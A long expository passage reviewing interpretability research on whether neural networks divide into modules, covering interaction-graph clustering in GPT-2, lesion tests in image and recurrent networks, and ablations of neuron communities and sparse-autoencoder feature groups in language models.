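LIB hardly increased sparsity in GPT-2 small. It was sparser than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were small and noisy. In their own summary of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues write that sparsity did not increase at all. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on simple children's stories, LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer.

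The four most important features examined in GPT-2 small are interpretable, and all of them track position in the text. One marks the first position, one grows steadily with position, and the other two rise and fall in waves. Position explains about 97% of their variance. The first two have strong edges to most of the features coming out of the attention layer, which makes sense because attention often depends on position.

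Most of the other features made little sense. Feature 109, for instance, was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained the texts on which it was moderately active. The edges were also hard to interpret.

The researchers report finding no evidence of modularity in the language models, but the paper gives no modularity scores for these graphs and doesn't compare them with randomised ones. The conclusion seems to rest mostly on how dense the graphs were and how little the researchers could interpret in them. Those are fair reasons to give up on the method for GPT-2, but they don't establish how modular GPT-2 is.

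### Why the method failed

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that superposition explains the language-model results. If thousands of features share 768 dimensions, every LIB feature has to mix many of them, and mixed features have edges throughout the interaction graph. One reader of their forum post saw a tension between this explanation and the theory behind LIB, which starts from weights that have more freedom than they need. The reader thought a network with overcrowded activations could still have such weights, but only if its relationship to its data were rather special and perhaps fragile.

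Overcrowding can't explain the trouble with modular addition. Addition modulo 113 has only 56 distinct frequencies, and each needs two directions, so even a network that used all of them would need just 112 of its 128 dimensions.

A poor choice of coordinates is more plausible in that case. LIB separates directions by how strongly they affect the next layer. If two frequencies affect it equally strongly, every mixture of them does too, so the method cannot distinguish the pure directions from the mixtures. For example, if the directions for frequencies 49 and 38 both have a singular value of 5, so do their sum and difference, scaled to the same length, and LIB may return those instead. PCA has the same weakness when two directions have equal variance, which would explain why both methods found about the same number of pure features.

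LIB may have done worse in GPT-2 small than in TinyStories-1M partly because it had less data. The researchers computed gradients on 512,000 tokens for GPT-2 small and about ten million for TinyStories-1M. But TinyStories-1M is also far smaller, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Using ten million tokens for GPT-2 small would have taken roughly 470 GPU-hours instead of 24. The researchers decided against using more data because even a gain like the one in TinyStories-1M would have left the graph too dense for their purposes.

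The modularity score is another possible cause. The usual score favours cutting a graph as deep as GPT-2's by depth, and in the addition network the communities matched the frequencies only after the resolution was changed. The score can't explain why the GPT-2 graph is dense, because the edge-ablation test doesn't use it, but averaging over a dataset could. If each sentence needed only 2% of the edges but different sentences needed different ones, the averaged graph would be dense even though each computation was sparse.

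Finally, language models may not have modules of this kind. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used spectral clustering on pre-trained models and found that the clusters were highly entangled. They then trained networks, including modular addition transformers and GPT-2, with a penalty on interactions between clusters. This made the clusters more separate and the circuits smaller, but the clusters did not specialise more in particular tasks, so weak interaction between groups is not enough to give each group a distinct function.

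That is some evidence against modules, but the LIB result adds little to it. There were good reasons to expect one module per frequency in the addition networks, and the method still missed them in most seeds, so its failure to find modules in GPT-2 is about what we would see whether or not GPT-2 has any. Overcrowding seems the most likely of the explanations for GPT-2 to matter, since changing the score or using more data would not fix it.

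### Trying again with more features

In a similar test in 2025, Deng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract 16,384 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B, about seven times as many as the layer has dimensions. They had no known algorithm to compare their groups of features with, but they knew what each prompt required. For example, naming the capital of China requires combining a concept (China) with a relation (capital of).

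The groups matched these parts fairly well. The strongest China group was the same for prompts about the country's capital and its currency. When the researchers removed this group, the most probable answer to the question about the capital changed from "Beijing" to "Madrid", so the model still named a capital, but the wrong one. When they removed the group for "capital of" instead, the most probable answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing". Swapping one relation group for another worked in 93% of the tests on country facts and 98% of those on translation, but in only 23% of those on verbs.

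This only partly repeats the LIB experiment, because the edges measure joint activity instead of influence, and the search for groups didn't use a modularity score. Automatically generated descriptions of the features were also a poor guide to what the groups did. For example, for prompts about Spain, no group had a description that mentioned Spain.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied the Leiden algorithm to models trained on gene activity in single cells. One model, Geneformer, had 141 communities of features that were active together, with 6 to 12 in each layer. Those in the earliest layer corresponded to known biological functions such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. But genes with related functions tend to be active in the same cells, so such communities could reflect patterns in the data without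 showing how the model processes them. This would fit the paper's other main finding, that the features contain little information about which genes regulate which.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) simplifies many circuits for similar tasks by merging features, then groups the features that are often merged together. In the task of continuing a numbered sequence, one group contained features that recognise an opening bracket, and another contained induction features, which detect repeated text. This match between groups and known functions is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples.

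For modular addition itself, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) used crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but can learn one set of features for several layers. It trained them with a penalty that pushes each neuron to depend mainly on one feature. Once a single feature accounted for more than about 60% of a neuron, the crosscoder's errors rose sharply. The authors had expected this because each neuron handles both the sine and the cosine of its frequency. The result suggests that the sine and cosine features belong in one module, although the experiment didn't search for communities.

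Some researchers have also removed whole groups from graphs that measure influence. *ADAG* (2026) clusters the neurons in an attribution graph for a single prompt and sets a cluster's activations to zero. In one example, a language model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a cluster labelled as about capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas", and removing one about Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing most of the other clusters, one at a time, had little effect. Those clusters may be unimportant for this prompt, or other clusters may be able to compensate when one is removed.

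## Ablating clusters of neurons in image classifiers

Suppose we remove a cluster of 20 neurons from a network that classifies handwritten digits. If accuracy on 8s falls by 40 percentage points and accuracy on the other digits hardly changes, the cluster is probably a module for recognising 8s. If accuracy falls by 20 points on every digit, the network depends on the cluster, but we have no evidence that the cluster has a separate function. And if removing 20 random neurons from the same layer lowers accuracy on 8s just as much, the result is no evidence that the clustering found a module. So for a cluster to count as a module, removing it must reduce performance, mainly on one function, and both the size of the drop and its concentration on that function must be greater than for random groups of the same size in the same layer.

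Hod and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2021 on image classifiers of several sizes. They call a group of neurons *important* if removing it lowers accuracy, and *coherent* if its neurons respond to the same feature of the input.

### Clusters and random controls

Their smallest networks were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and convolutional networks with three convolutional layers of 64 channels, both trained on the MNIST digits. They also trained deeper VGG networks, with 13 convolutional layers, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained five copies of each network. For ImageNet, they used VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18 networks that others had trained.

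They clustered each network in four ways, using either weights or correlated activations as edges, and clustering either the whole network at once or each layer with its neighbouring layers. They then split every cluster by layer, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. They compared each of these *subclusters* with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer, leaving out subclusters that had only one neuron or filled the layer.

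So they never removed a whole cluster if it spanned several layers. If a cluster had ten channels in each of a VGG's 13 layers, they would remove ten at a time, never all 130 at once.

The random groups also don't match the subclusters in how influential their neurons are. If the clustering tends to put a layer's most influential neurons together, removing them will do more damage than removing a random group, even if those neurons have nothing else in common. Shilov and colleagues' control, which shuffled neurons between communities, avoids this problem.

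### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

A network has many subclusters, so Hod and colleagues need a way to combine the results. They first rank each subcluster among 20 groups, itself and its 19 controls. If it does the most damage, its percentile *p* is 0.025. If it comes second, *p* is 0.075, and so on in steps of 0.05 up to 0.975 for the least damage. For *n* subclusters, the *Fisher statistic* is

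$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

If the subclusters were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and *F* would be about 0.98. A higher value means unusually many subclusters rank near the top. The top ranks affect *F* the most, because a subcluster in first place adds 3.69 to the sum, one in tenth place adds 0.74 and one in last place adds 0.03.

The *effect measure* uses the size of the damage instead of the rank. If removing a subcluster lowers accuracy by *x*, and removing one of its random groups lowers it by μ on average, the subcluster scores

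$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

This score is 1 if the damage is equal, 1.5 if the subcluster does three times as much, and 0 if it does none. The effect measure for a network is the average score of its subclusters.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can support different conclusions. Suppose a network has ten subclusters, and removing a random group of neurons lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point on average. Removing any one of three subclusters lowers accuracy by 3 points, and each ranks first. Removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 0.5 points, and each ranks 17th. The Fisher statistic is (3 × 3.69 + 7 × 0.19)/10 = 1.24, so more of the subclusters are important than we would expect by chance. The effect measure is (3 × 1.5 + 7 × 0.67)/10 = 0.92, so the typical subcluster is less important than a random group.

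The effect measure also differs from the average damage, because no subcluster can score more than 2. If ablating one subcluster did 20 points of damage and ablating each of the other nine did 0.5, the average damage would be about 2.5 points, well above the 1 point for random groups, but the effect measure would be only 0.79.

With 19 controls, a subcluster with no special role ranks first one time in 20. The Fisher statistic can therefore show that a network has more high-ranking subclusters than expected by chance, but not which of them are modules. Identifying the modules would take many more controls for each subcluster.

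### How important the clusters were

For clusterings of the whole network, the lesions gave these results:

| Network | Fisher statistic, weight graph | Fisher statistic, correlation graph | Effect measure, weight graph | Effect measure, correlation graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.123 | 0.883 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.837 | 1.078 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.682 | 0.926 |
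| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.205 | 1.129 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.926 | 0.979 |

The Fisher statistic was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations of network and method, including the layer-by-layer clusterings, and significantly so in 19 after correcting for the number of tests. The statistic would be 1.50 if 19% of the subclusters did more damage than all of their controls and the rest were no different from random groups, and 2.54 if that share were 58%.

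The effect measure was above 1 in only 7 of the 20 combinations. In five of those, all four clusterings of VGG-16 and one of the MLP, it was more than two standard errors above 1. Hod and colleagues conclude that important clusters are more common than expected by chance, but that clusters are not always more important on average than random groups. They still count this as a positive result because they see clustering as a way to screen a network for groups worth a closer look. Screening requires only some clusters to be unusually important, whereas dividing a whole network into modules requires most of them to be.

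Whether the edges came from weights or correlations made little difference. Across the ten pairs of clusterings, the weight graph had the higher Fisher statistic six times and the correlation graph four times. The researchers found this somewhat unexpected, since a weight graph contains no information about what the network does on data. The result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that measuring interactions will reveal better groups. However, the study didn't try gradients, which made a large difference in Shilov and colleagues' comparison of scores.

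### Coherence without class labels

One test of coherence uses the same lesions and measures the difference between the largest and smallest loss of accuracy on any class. In the opening example, this range is about 40 points for the cluster that recognises 8s and 0 for the cluster whose lesion lowers accuracy equally on every digit.

By this test, the clusters were not coherent. The Fisher statistic was significant in only 2 of the 20 combinations, both CIFAR-10 VGGs clustered by weights, and the effect measure was below 1 in every case. Removing a cluster usually harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. This is partly expected where removing the typical cluster did little damage, because a lesion that changes nothing has a range of zero. But in VGG-16, removing clusters did more damage than removing random groups, and the damage was still spread more evenly. The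 result was less one-sided in VGGs trained without dropout or a penalty on the weights, which should have fewer redundant neurons, with effect measures between 0.995 and 1.077.

A cluster can have a function without favouring one class. For example, a cluster that detects fur or wheels would help identify many classes. To look for such functions, Hod and colleagues used *feature visualisation*, which adjusts an image step by step to excite a chosen group of neurons as much as possible. If a single image can strongly excite the whole group, the group's neurons probably respond to related features.

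This test covered VGG-19 instead of ResNet18. The Fisher statistic was significant in 15 of 20 combinations, and four of the five non-significant results were in the small convolutional networks. Most of the differences were small, with the effect measure below 1.10 except in the CIFAR-10 VGGs clustered by correlations, where it reached 1.33 and 1.38. The researchers also checked how confidently the network assigned each optimised image to a class, and found significantly higher confidence than for random groups in only 4 of the 20 combinations. They conclude that the clusters are coherent with respect to input features but not class labels.

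The visualisation score favours correlation graphs, though. Neurons whose activations are correlated on real images should be easier to excite with a single image, whatever the network uses them for. The score also counts strongly negative values before the ReLU as excitation, although the ReLU sets them to zero before the next layer. So the score is good evidence that the neurons in a cluster respond to related inputs, but not that they serve a common function.

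In another experiment, the researchers knew what the clusters should look like. They squeezed two digits side by side into one image and trained MLPs to output the sum of the digits modulo 10. Almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups of neurons. This matches the structure of the task well, but the evidence consists of pictures showing which pixels each cluster's neurons correlate with. It would be more convincing if removing a left-half cluster made the network misread only the left digit.

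### Lesions in recurrent networks

A *recurrent* network reads its input one step at a time and feeds its activations back into itself, so the same neurons process every step. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023) trained such networks with 100 recurrent neurons. They ran the Louvain algorithm on the correlations between the neurons' activations, using a version of modularity that treats positive and negative correlations separately.

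In one task, the network receives two noisy signals and has to choose the one with the higher average. The algorithm found four communities. One became more active as the evidence favoured the first signal, and another as it favoured the second. The other two were active at the start and end of the period before the decision.

The researchers then cut the connections from one community to the output neurons. When they cut off the first community, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on trials where the first signal was the right answer but didn't change on trials where the second was. Cutting off the second community had the opposite effect.

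That lesion's effect is as specific as it could be, but the task has only two answers. If one group of neurons raises the first output and another raises the second, cutting off the first group makes the network choose the second signal every time, so it gets every trial of one kind right and every trial of the other kind wrong. The two communities clearly have opposite effects on the output, but they may not do separate computations. The reported statistics also compare the two kinds of trial with each other, not the communities with random groups of neurons.

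A second experiment, on 100 networks, removed connections between recurrent neurons and left the outputs intact. Removing connections inside one group weakened the network's response to one signal but had little effect on its response to the other. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms. However, the researchers grouped the neurons by the signs of their input weights, so the experiment doesn't directly test communities found from activity.

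Tanner and colleagues also asked whether neurons with correlated activations have similar effects. They removed each neuron in turn and measured how far this moved the network's next state, starting from a grid of states. Pairs of neurons with more correlated activations tended to have more similar effects when removed. The correlation between these two measures was 0.59 in a network trained to respond to one signal and hold back on another, and 0.26 in a network trained to compare two signals. In both networks, the communities matched the pattern of removal effects better than 1,000 random reassignments of the neurons did.

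The measure itself produces part of this agreement. Removing a neuron changes the next state mostly where the neuron was active, so two neurons that are active in the same states tend to have similar lesion effects. The measure also records only how far the state moves, not in which direction, so two neurons that push it in opposite directions can look alike. This may be why the result seems to contradict Lange and colleagues, who compared which outputs each neuron affects and found that groups with similar activity had little in common with groups with similar effects.

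### Networks trained on many tasks

Specific harm is easier to test for in a network that does several tasks, because a module for one operation should matter only to the tasks that need it. In 2019, researchers trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 tasks that neuroscientists use with animals. They grouped the units by how much each one's activity varied during each task, and found about 15 clusters in one network. They then removed the clusters one at a time, which showed that one was specialised for tasks that require a response in the opposite direction to the stimulus, and two others for decisions based on one of the two kinds of input.

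The clustering already used information about the tasks, so some of this specialisation was expected. The number of clusters also depended heavily on the activation function, a design choice unrelated to the tasks. Most networks with the ReLU or a smooth version of it had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with functions that level off for large inputs had two, the fewest the method allowed.

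*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* examines which tasks are harmed by removing a cluster, and when during a task the removal has an effect. Removing one cluster hurt performance only on tasks in which the network has to wait before responding. In those tasks, the removal barely changed the network's activity while the stimulus was present, but changed it markedly during the response. We would expect this if the cluster turned a remembered stimulus into a response.

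Most of these experiments test only whether a cluster is necessary. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also tests whether one is sufficient, by leaving it active and cutting off the others. The clusters' labels proved too simple, since the same cluster could play quite different roles in two versions of a task that differed only in the kind of input.

Clusters based on wiring have also given mixed results. In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, a recurrent network that recognises human activities formed four communities when trained with a penalty on connections, but not when trained for performance alone. Removing a community reduced accuracy on some activities far more than on others, and sometimes left accuracy on an activity unchanged or even improved it.

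### Does a higher modularity score mean more separate functions?

These experiments test particular divisions, so they don't show whether lesions have more selective effects in networks with higher modularity scores. Béna and Goodman (2021) addressed this question more directly in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* by building networks whose modularity they could set in advance.

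Each network has two recurrent groups of 100 neurons, and each group receives a different handwritten digit. The network has to output one group's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other group's digit otherwise. To do this, each group can recognise its own digit and pass on only one bit, whether that digit is odd or even.

Every neuron has connections to all the neurons in its own group. Between the groups, only a fraction *p* of the possible connections exist. Connections inside the groups are therefore 1/(1 + *p*) of the total, and chance would give one half, so

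$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

| Connections from each group to the other, out of 10,000 | Modularity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | Little or none |
| about 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| about 100 | 0.49 | Beginning to rise on two of three measures |
| 1 | 0.4999 | Highest |

The third measure started rising earlier, but did not rise much until modularity reached about 0.4. A modularity of 0.35 is 70% of the maximum for two groups and lies within Newman and Girvan's typical range for networks with strong communities, but two groups of neurons with that score could still have almost no specialisation.

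This is probably because modularity depends on the share of connections that cross between the groups, whereas specialisation depends on how much information those connections carry. A hundred connections are only 1% of the possible ones, but they can carry much more than one bit, so each group can easily learn the other's digit as well as its own.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with groups of 25 neurons and added an ablation test. They train an extra readout to name both digits from the activations of the two groups, then silence one group and see which digit the readout can no longer name. Let $M_{gk}$ be how much the readout depends on group *g* for digit *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Specialisation is

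$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|(M_{00}-M_{01})-(M_{10}-M_{11})\big|$$

*S* is 0.8 if each group scores 0.9 for its own digit and 0.1 for the other, and 0 if both groups matter equally for both digits. Specialisation was weak even when modularity was above 0.4, and it rose steeply only as modularity approached its maximum of 0.5. Two other measures, one based on what a new classifier could learn from each group and one based on correlations, followed the same trend.

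A higher modularity score went with cleaner separation under ablation, but over most of its range the score predicted that separation poorly. Specialisation was weaker if both groups received both digits or if the two digits were often the same, and stronger if the groups had fewer neurons. None of these changes alters the fraction *p*, so networks with the same modularity score can differ widely in how specialised their groups are.

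Specialisation also changed while a network was running. If the groups had many connections between them, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to exchange information. Silencing a group before and after that point could therefore give different results, even though the connections and the modularity score are the same.

Béna and Goodman's score comes from the wiring, so their result doesn't apply directly to interaction graphs. If the few connections between the groups carry strong signals, a graph of measured interactions would have heavier edges between them and a lower score. A score computed from interactions might predict specialisation better. But Golechha and colleagues found that penalising interactions between clusters made the clusters more separate without making them more specialised, which is a reason to doubt it.

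A network can also have separate functions without separate wiring. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues describe recurrent networks in which neurons with similar activity specialise in the same sub-task, although they aren't especially strongly connected to one another. A low score for a weight graph is therefore not good evidence that a network lacks modules.

No study appears to have tested whether a higher modularity score for a measured interaction graph predicts cleaner separation under ablation. A test would need many networks trained on the same task, as in Lange and colleagues' experiment, but with a task that has clearly separate parts. It would measure how much more specific the harm is from ablating communities than from ablating random groups, and check whether this difference is larger in networks with higher scores.

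## Ablating neuron communities in language models

After a lesion to an image classifier with ten classes, researchers can measure its accuracy on each class. But a language model chooses among more than 100,000 possible tokens, and nobody has a list of the functions it uses to choose, so Shilov and colleagues test the necessity and sufficiency of their communities in Llama-3.1-8B one prompt at a time.

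### Three tests on each prompt

The researchers compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an ablation using the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* before the ablation and *q*(*t*) is its probability afterwards. The KL divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If the model gave one token a probability of 1 before the ablation, the KL divergence is 0.2 when that probability falls to 82%, 0.7 when it falls to just under 50%, and 5 when it falls to 0.7%.

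Every test applies to a set of layers *S* in which the community has neurons, and only to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. The last column gives the results for a community that affects which words follow "an":

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in *S* | KL divergence needed to pass | Median for "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
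| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

A community has to pass all three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. The layer necessity test is needed because some layers may contribute nothing to a prediction. Zeroing every neuron in those layers would not change the output, so any community in them would look sufficient.

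The researchers don't know in advance which layers matter for a community, so they try ablating it in every unbroken run in the list of its layers. For a community with neurons in layers 2, 5 and 8, they make six attempts: each layer alone, 2 with 5, 5 with 8, and all three. They skip prompts on which none of the community's neurons is among the five most influential in its layer.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

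After the words "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. When the researchers remove the "an" community, the top prediction becomes "crucial" (33%), which fits the meaning but would need "a" instead of "an".

This community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end with the article "an". The passes alone can't show how often the community matters when the article appears, so the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. They focused on the community's six neurons in layers 2 to 14, each of which is in a different layer.

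The medians in the table come from these 8,000 prompts. Removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's original top prediction by 0.42 on average, a large change given that prediction's average probability of 0.57. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six MLP layers, changed it by only 0.08. So on most of these prompts, ten neurons were enough to replace all six layers at the position where the model makes its prediction.

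Removing the six neurons gave a higher median KL divergence than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. This may be because the other neurons promote words based on meaning, while the six suppress those that start with a consonant. Removing only the six would then leave the model assigning high probability to wrong words. If nearly all the neurons were removed, the model might just spread its probability over many words, which would give a lower KL divergence.

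Removing the community had little effect on a few prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", where the next word is "example". The model presumably has other ways to complete a familiar phrase, so a community that handles most cases of a grammatical rule isn't necessary for all of them.

### Members that can replace one another

To find out how each of the six neurons contributes, the researchers used 100 prompts on which the community passes and tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing each neuron. In every test, they kept the always-on neurons active and set all other MLP neurons in the six layers to zero.

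| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any single neuron barely affects the prediction, but removing all six destroys it. This is true even of the neuron in layer 14, which recovers most of the effect alone. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The neurons outside the community in these layers are already at zero, so they can't be compensating for the missing one. Most of the redundancy must therefore be within the community, although later layers might also help.

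Ablating one neuron at a time, with the rest of the group intact, would miss this community completely, since each neuron would seem unnecessary. If we instead removed neurons one after another, leaving out each one whose removal does no harm, we might keep only the neurons in layers 5 and 14, which do nearly as well as all six. We would then never learn that the other four can also contribute. Testing the whole group avoids both errors, but it can't show that every member is needed.

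Another community copies a name from earlier in the text. In one example, the prompt mentions malware disguised as "Delta.exe" and ends with "should check the". The model predicts "Delta" next, but after the researchers remove the community's seven neurons, it predicts "location".

This community depends heavily on a single neuron in layer 23. When the researchers removed only that neuron, the mean KL divergence rose from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of a prediction, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the prediction's probability fell below 0.1%. The other MLP neurons in the community's layers were again set to zero, so the effect might be smaller in the intact model, where some of them could compensate.

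The two communities pass the same tests but have very different internal structures. In the copying community, the neuron in layer 23 may do most of the copying while the others assist, or the neurons may carry out successive steps that all depend on it. Removing neurons can't distinguish these possibilities. We would also need to measure what each neuron responds to and how it affects the next one.

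### How many prompts the communities cover

Shilov and colleagues built their graph from ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text, plus about half a million from smaller sources such as program code and quiz questions. They tested the communities on another ten million prompts, or about 8.9 million after removing duplicates.

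A prompt counts as covered if at least one community passes all three tests on it:

| Layers in which one community passes | Largest community allowed | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

A covered prompt is only partly explained, because the tests leave untouched all the attention heads in the 32-layer model and every MLP layer outside *S*. A pass in one layer means that a small group of neurons can do that layer's work on this prompt, but we may still know nothing about how the rest of the model contributes to the prediction.

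The figures for four and twelve layers can also overstate how much the communities explain, because the tests treat *S* as a whole. Suppose a prediction depends on one neuron in layer 20 and on nothing in layers 21 to 23. A community that contains this neuron and one neuron from each of the next three layers would pass when the four layers are tested together, and would count towards the 8.7%, although three of its neurons don't affect the prediction. Testing each layer separately as well would show how often this happens.

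A prompt also has many chances to pass, because a community with neurons in 15 layers gives 120 runs of layers to test, and there are thousands of communities. The control therefore needs just as many chances, which the shuffled communities described earlier have. In that comparison, which used a tenth as many prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.91% and the real ones covered 9.94%.

The shuffled communities probably pass because a few neurons are very influential. If one neuron accounts for nearly all of a layer's effect on a prompt, any community containing it can pass in that layer, whatever its other members are. Some of the real communities' coverage probably comes from such neurons too. The comparison uses the weakest criterion, a pass in at least one layer, so we don't know what the shuffled communities would score if they had to pass in four or twelve layers.

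To see what the communities do, the researchers took 5,281 of them from one resolution (γ = 256), each of which covered at least ten prompts. They gave a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, up to 100 examples for each community, with the predictions before and after its removal. It sorted the communities into eight classes:

| Class | Share of the prompts the communities cover | Share of communities |
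|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a partial word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

A few grammar communities cover many prompts. Communities for common phrases are more numerous, but each covers fewer prompts. Only a small share of the covered prompts involve retrieval or computation. One community in this class has eight neurons and does addition. For the text "43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model correctly predicts "three", but without the community it predicts "four". Shilov and colleagues warn that the automatic labels may be inaccurate or too broad, so the table is a rough guide.

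The communities leave almost 90% of prompts uncovered. Some predictions on these prompts may depend on too many neurons for any small group to explain. But the search can also miss a small mechanism if the data contain too few examples of it, if the attribution score ranks its neurons too low, or if the algorithm splits them between communities. A prompt also remains uncovered if none of the layer sets tested is necessary for its prediction.

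The method scores and ablates neurons only at the last token, so it can't find the parts of a mechanism that act at earlier tokens. For the prompt "2+5=", some neurons might read the two numbers where they appear, and others might add them at the equals sign. The method could find the second group but would miss the first group and the connection between them. We therefore can't interpret the 10.3% as the share of the model's behaviour that small groups of neurons perform.

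### Damage to unrelated prompts

None of the three tests measures whether removing a community also damages predictions unrelated to its apparent function. If removing the "an" neurons also made the model worse at arithmetic, the community would still pass on "an" prompts. Shilov and colleagues repeat the subset ablations for three more communities, but again only on prompts where those communities pass.

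The 99.7% figure doesn't settle the question either. A community can fail on a prompt because it isn't sufficient there, even if removing it does a lot of damage. This is a particular concern for communities in early layers, which process every kind of text. One group that helps close parentheses has 32 neurons in eight of the model's first nine layers, and some of them could easily have other uses.

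A simple check would be to remove the community on a random sample of prompts and see whether the damage is concentrated on those that need its supposed function. We would also remove random groups with as many neurons in each layer as the community has. Shilov and colleagues compare the "an" community with six random neurons, but only on prompts ending in "an", so they show how important the community is for those prompts but not how selective it is.

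Deng and colleagues did measure damage to other tasks, using groups of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Before they removed anything, the model answered every question in three tasks correctly. They then removed groups associated with one task and tested the model on all three. When they tested it on the task the groups came from, they left out questions that overlapped with what they had removed.

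| Task of the ablated groups | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The groups for country facts are quite selective. Removing them hardly affects performance on verbs or questions about other countries, though translation gets slightly worse, perhaps because countries and their languages share some features. The verb groups look much less like modules, because removing them hurts all three tasks by similar amounts.

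The table has no random groups for comparison, so it is hard to say why ablating the verb groups does so much damage. They may contain features that every task needs, or just more features. For verbs and translation, the researchers often combined several connected pieces of the graph to represent one concept or relation.

Their choice of features also makes the groups look more selective. They dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens, and in preliminary tests, ablating features that fire often made the model's output incoherent. Ablating a group made only of rare features is less likely to disrupt unrelated text, whether or not those features work together.

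### Does the group do more than its strongest feature?

If one feature has nearly the same effect as the whole group, the effect is weak evidence for the grouping. Deng and colleagues tested this on country facts by repeating their swaps with only the most influential feature from each concept or relation:

| What the researchers swapped | Success with whole groups | Success with single features |
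|---|---|---|
| The country | 96% | 83% |
| The relation, such as "capital of" | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The groups do better, so the other features contribute something. But the single features already account for most of the success, much as one neuron dominates the "an" community. The fairest test would compare each group with a set of the same size, made up of the group's strongest feature and random others.

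Swapping both parts at once worked in 64% of translation tests but only 19% of verb tests. Country and relation groups therefore combine well, although the method doesn't produce such separable parts for every task.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a stricter control in its study of features that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. It ablates the selected features together and compares the result with ablating 20 random sets of the same size. The random features fire about as often and as strongly as the selected ones, so differences in activity aren't mistaken for differences in function. Ablating the selected features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type. The features were not communities in a graph, so the experiment doesn't test community detection, but the same control would work for communities.

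An autoencoder copies the model's activations imperfectly, so replacing them with its output changes the model even before we ablate anything. The researchers correct for this by adding the original error back, which leaves the ablated features as the only difference. Deng and colleagues used the autoencoder's output without this correction, so some of the changes they measured could come from the copying error.

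There is less evidence for transcoder features. Deng and colleagues tried their method on transcoders for the translation task and found some features that other researchers had selected by hand, but swaps succeeded only about 27% of the time. The library *CLT-Forge* (2026) lets users intervene on whole clusters of cross-layer transcoder features, but they have to define the clusters themselves. Apart from the small translation trial, no published test appears to ablate automatically detected communities of transcoder features.

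### Zeros, averages and random heads

Setting a neuron to zero can do damage that has little to do with the neuron's function. For example, suppose two neurons together lower the score of the word "fraction" by about the same amount in every text, and the rest of the model has learned to offset this by scoring the word higher. Zeroing the pair then makes "fraction" too likely everywhere, so the pair looks necessary even though its activity doesn't depend on the text.

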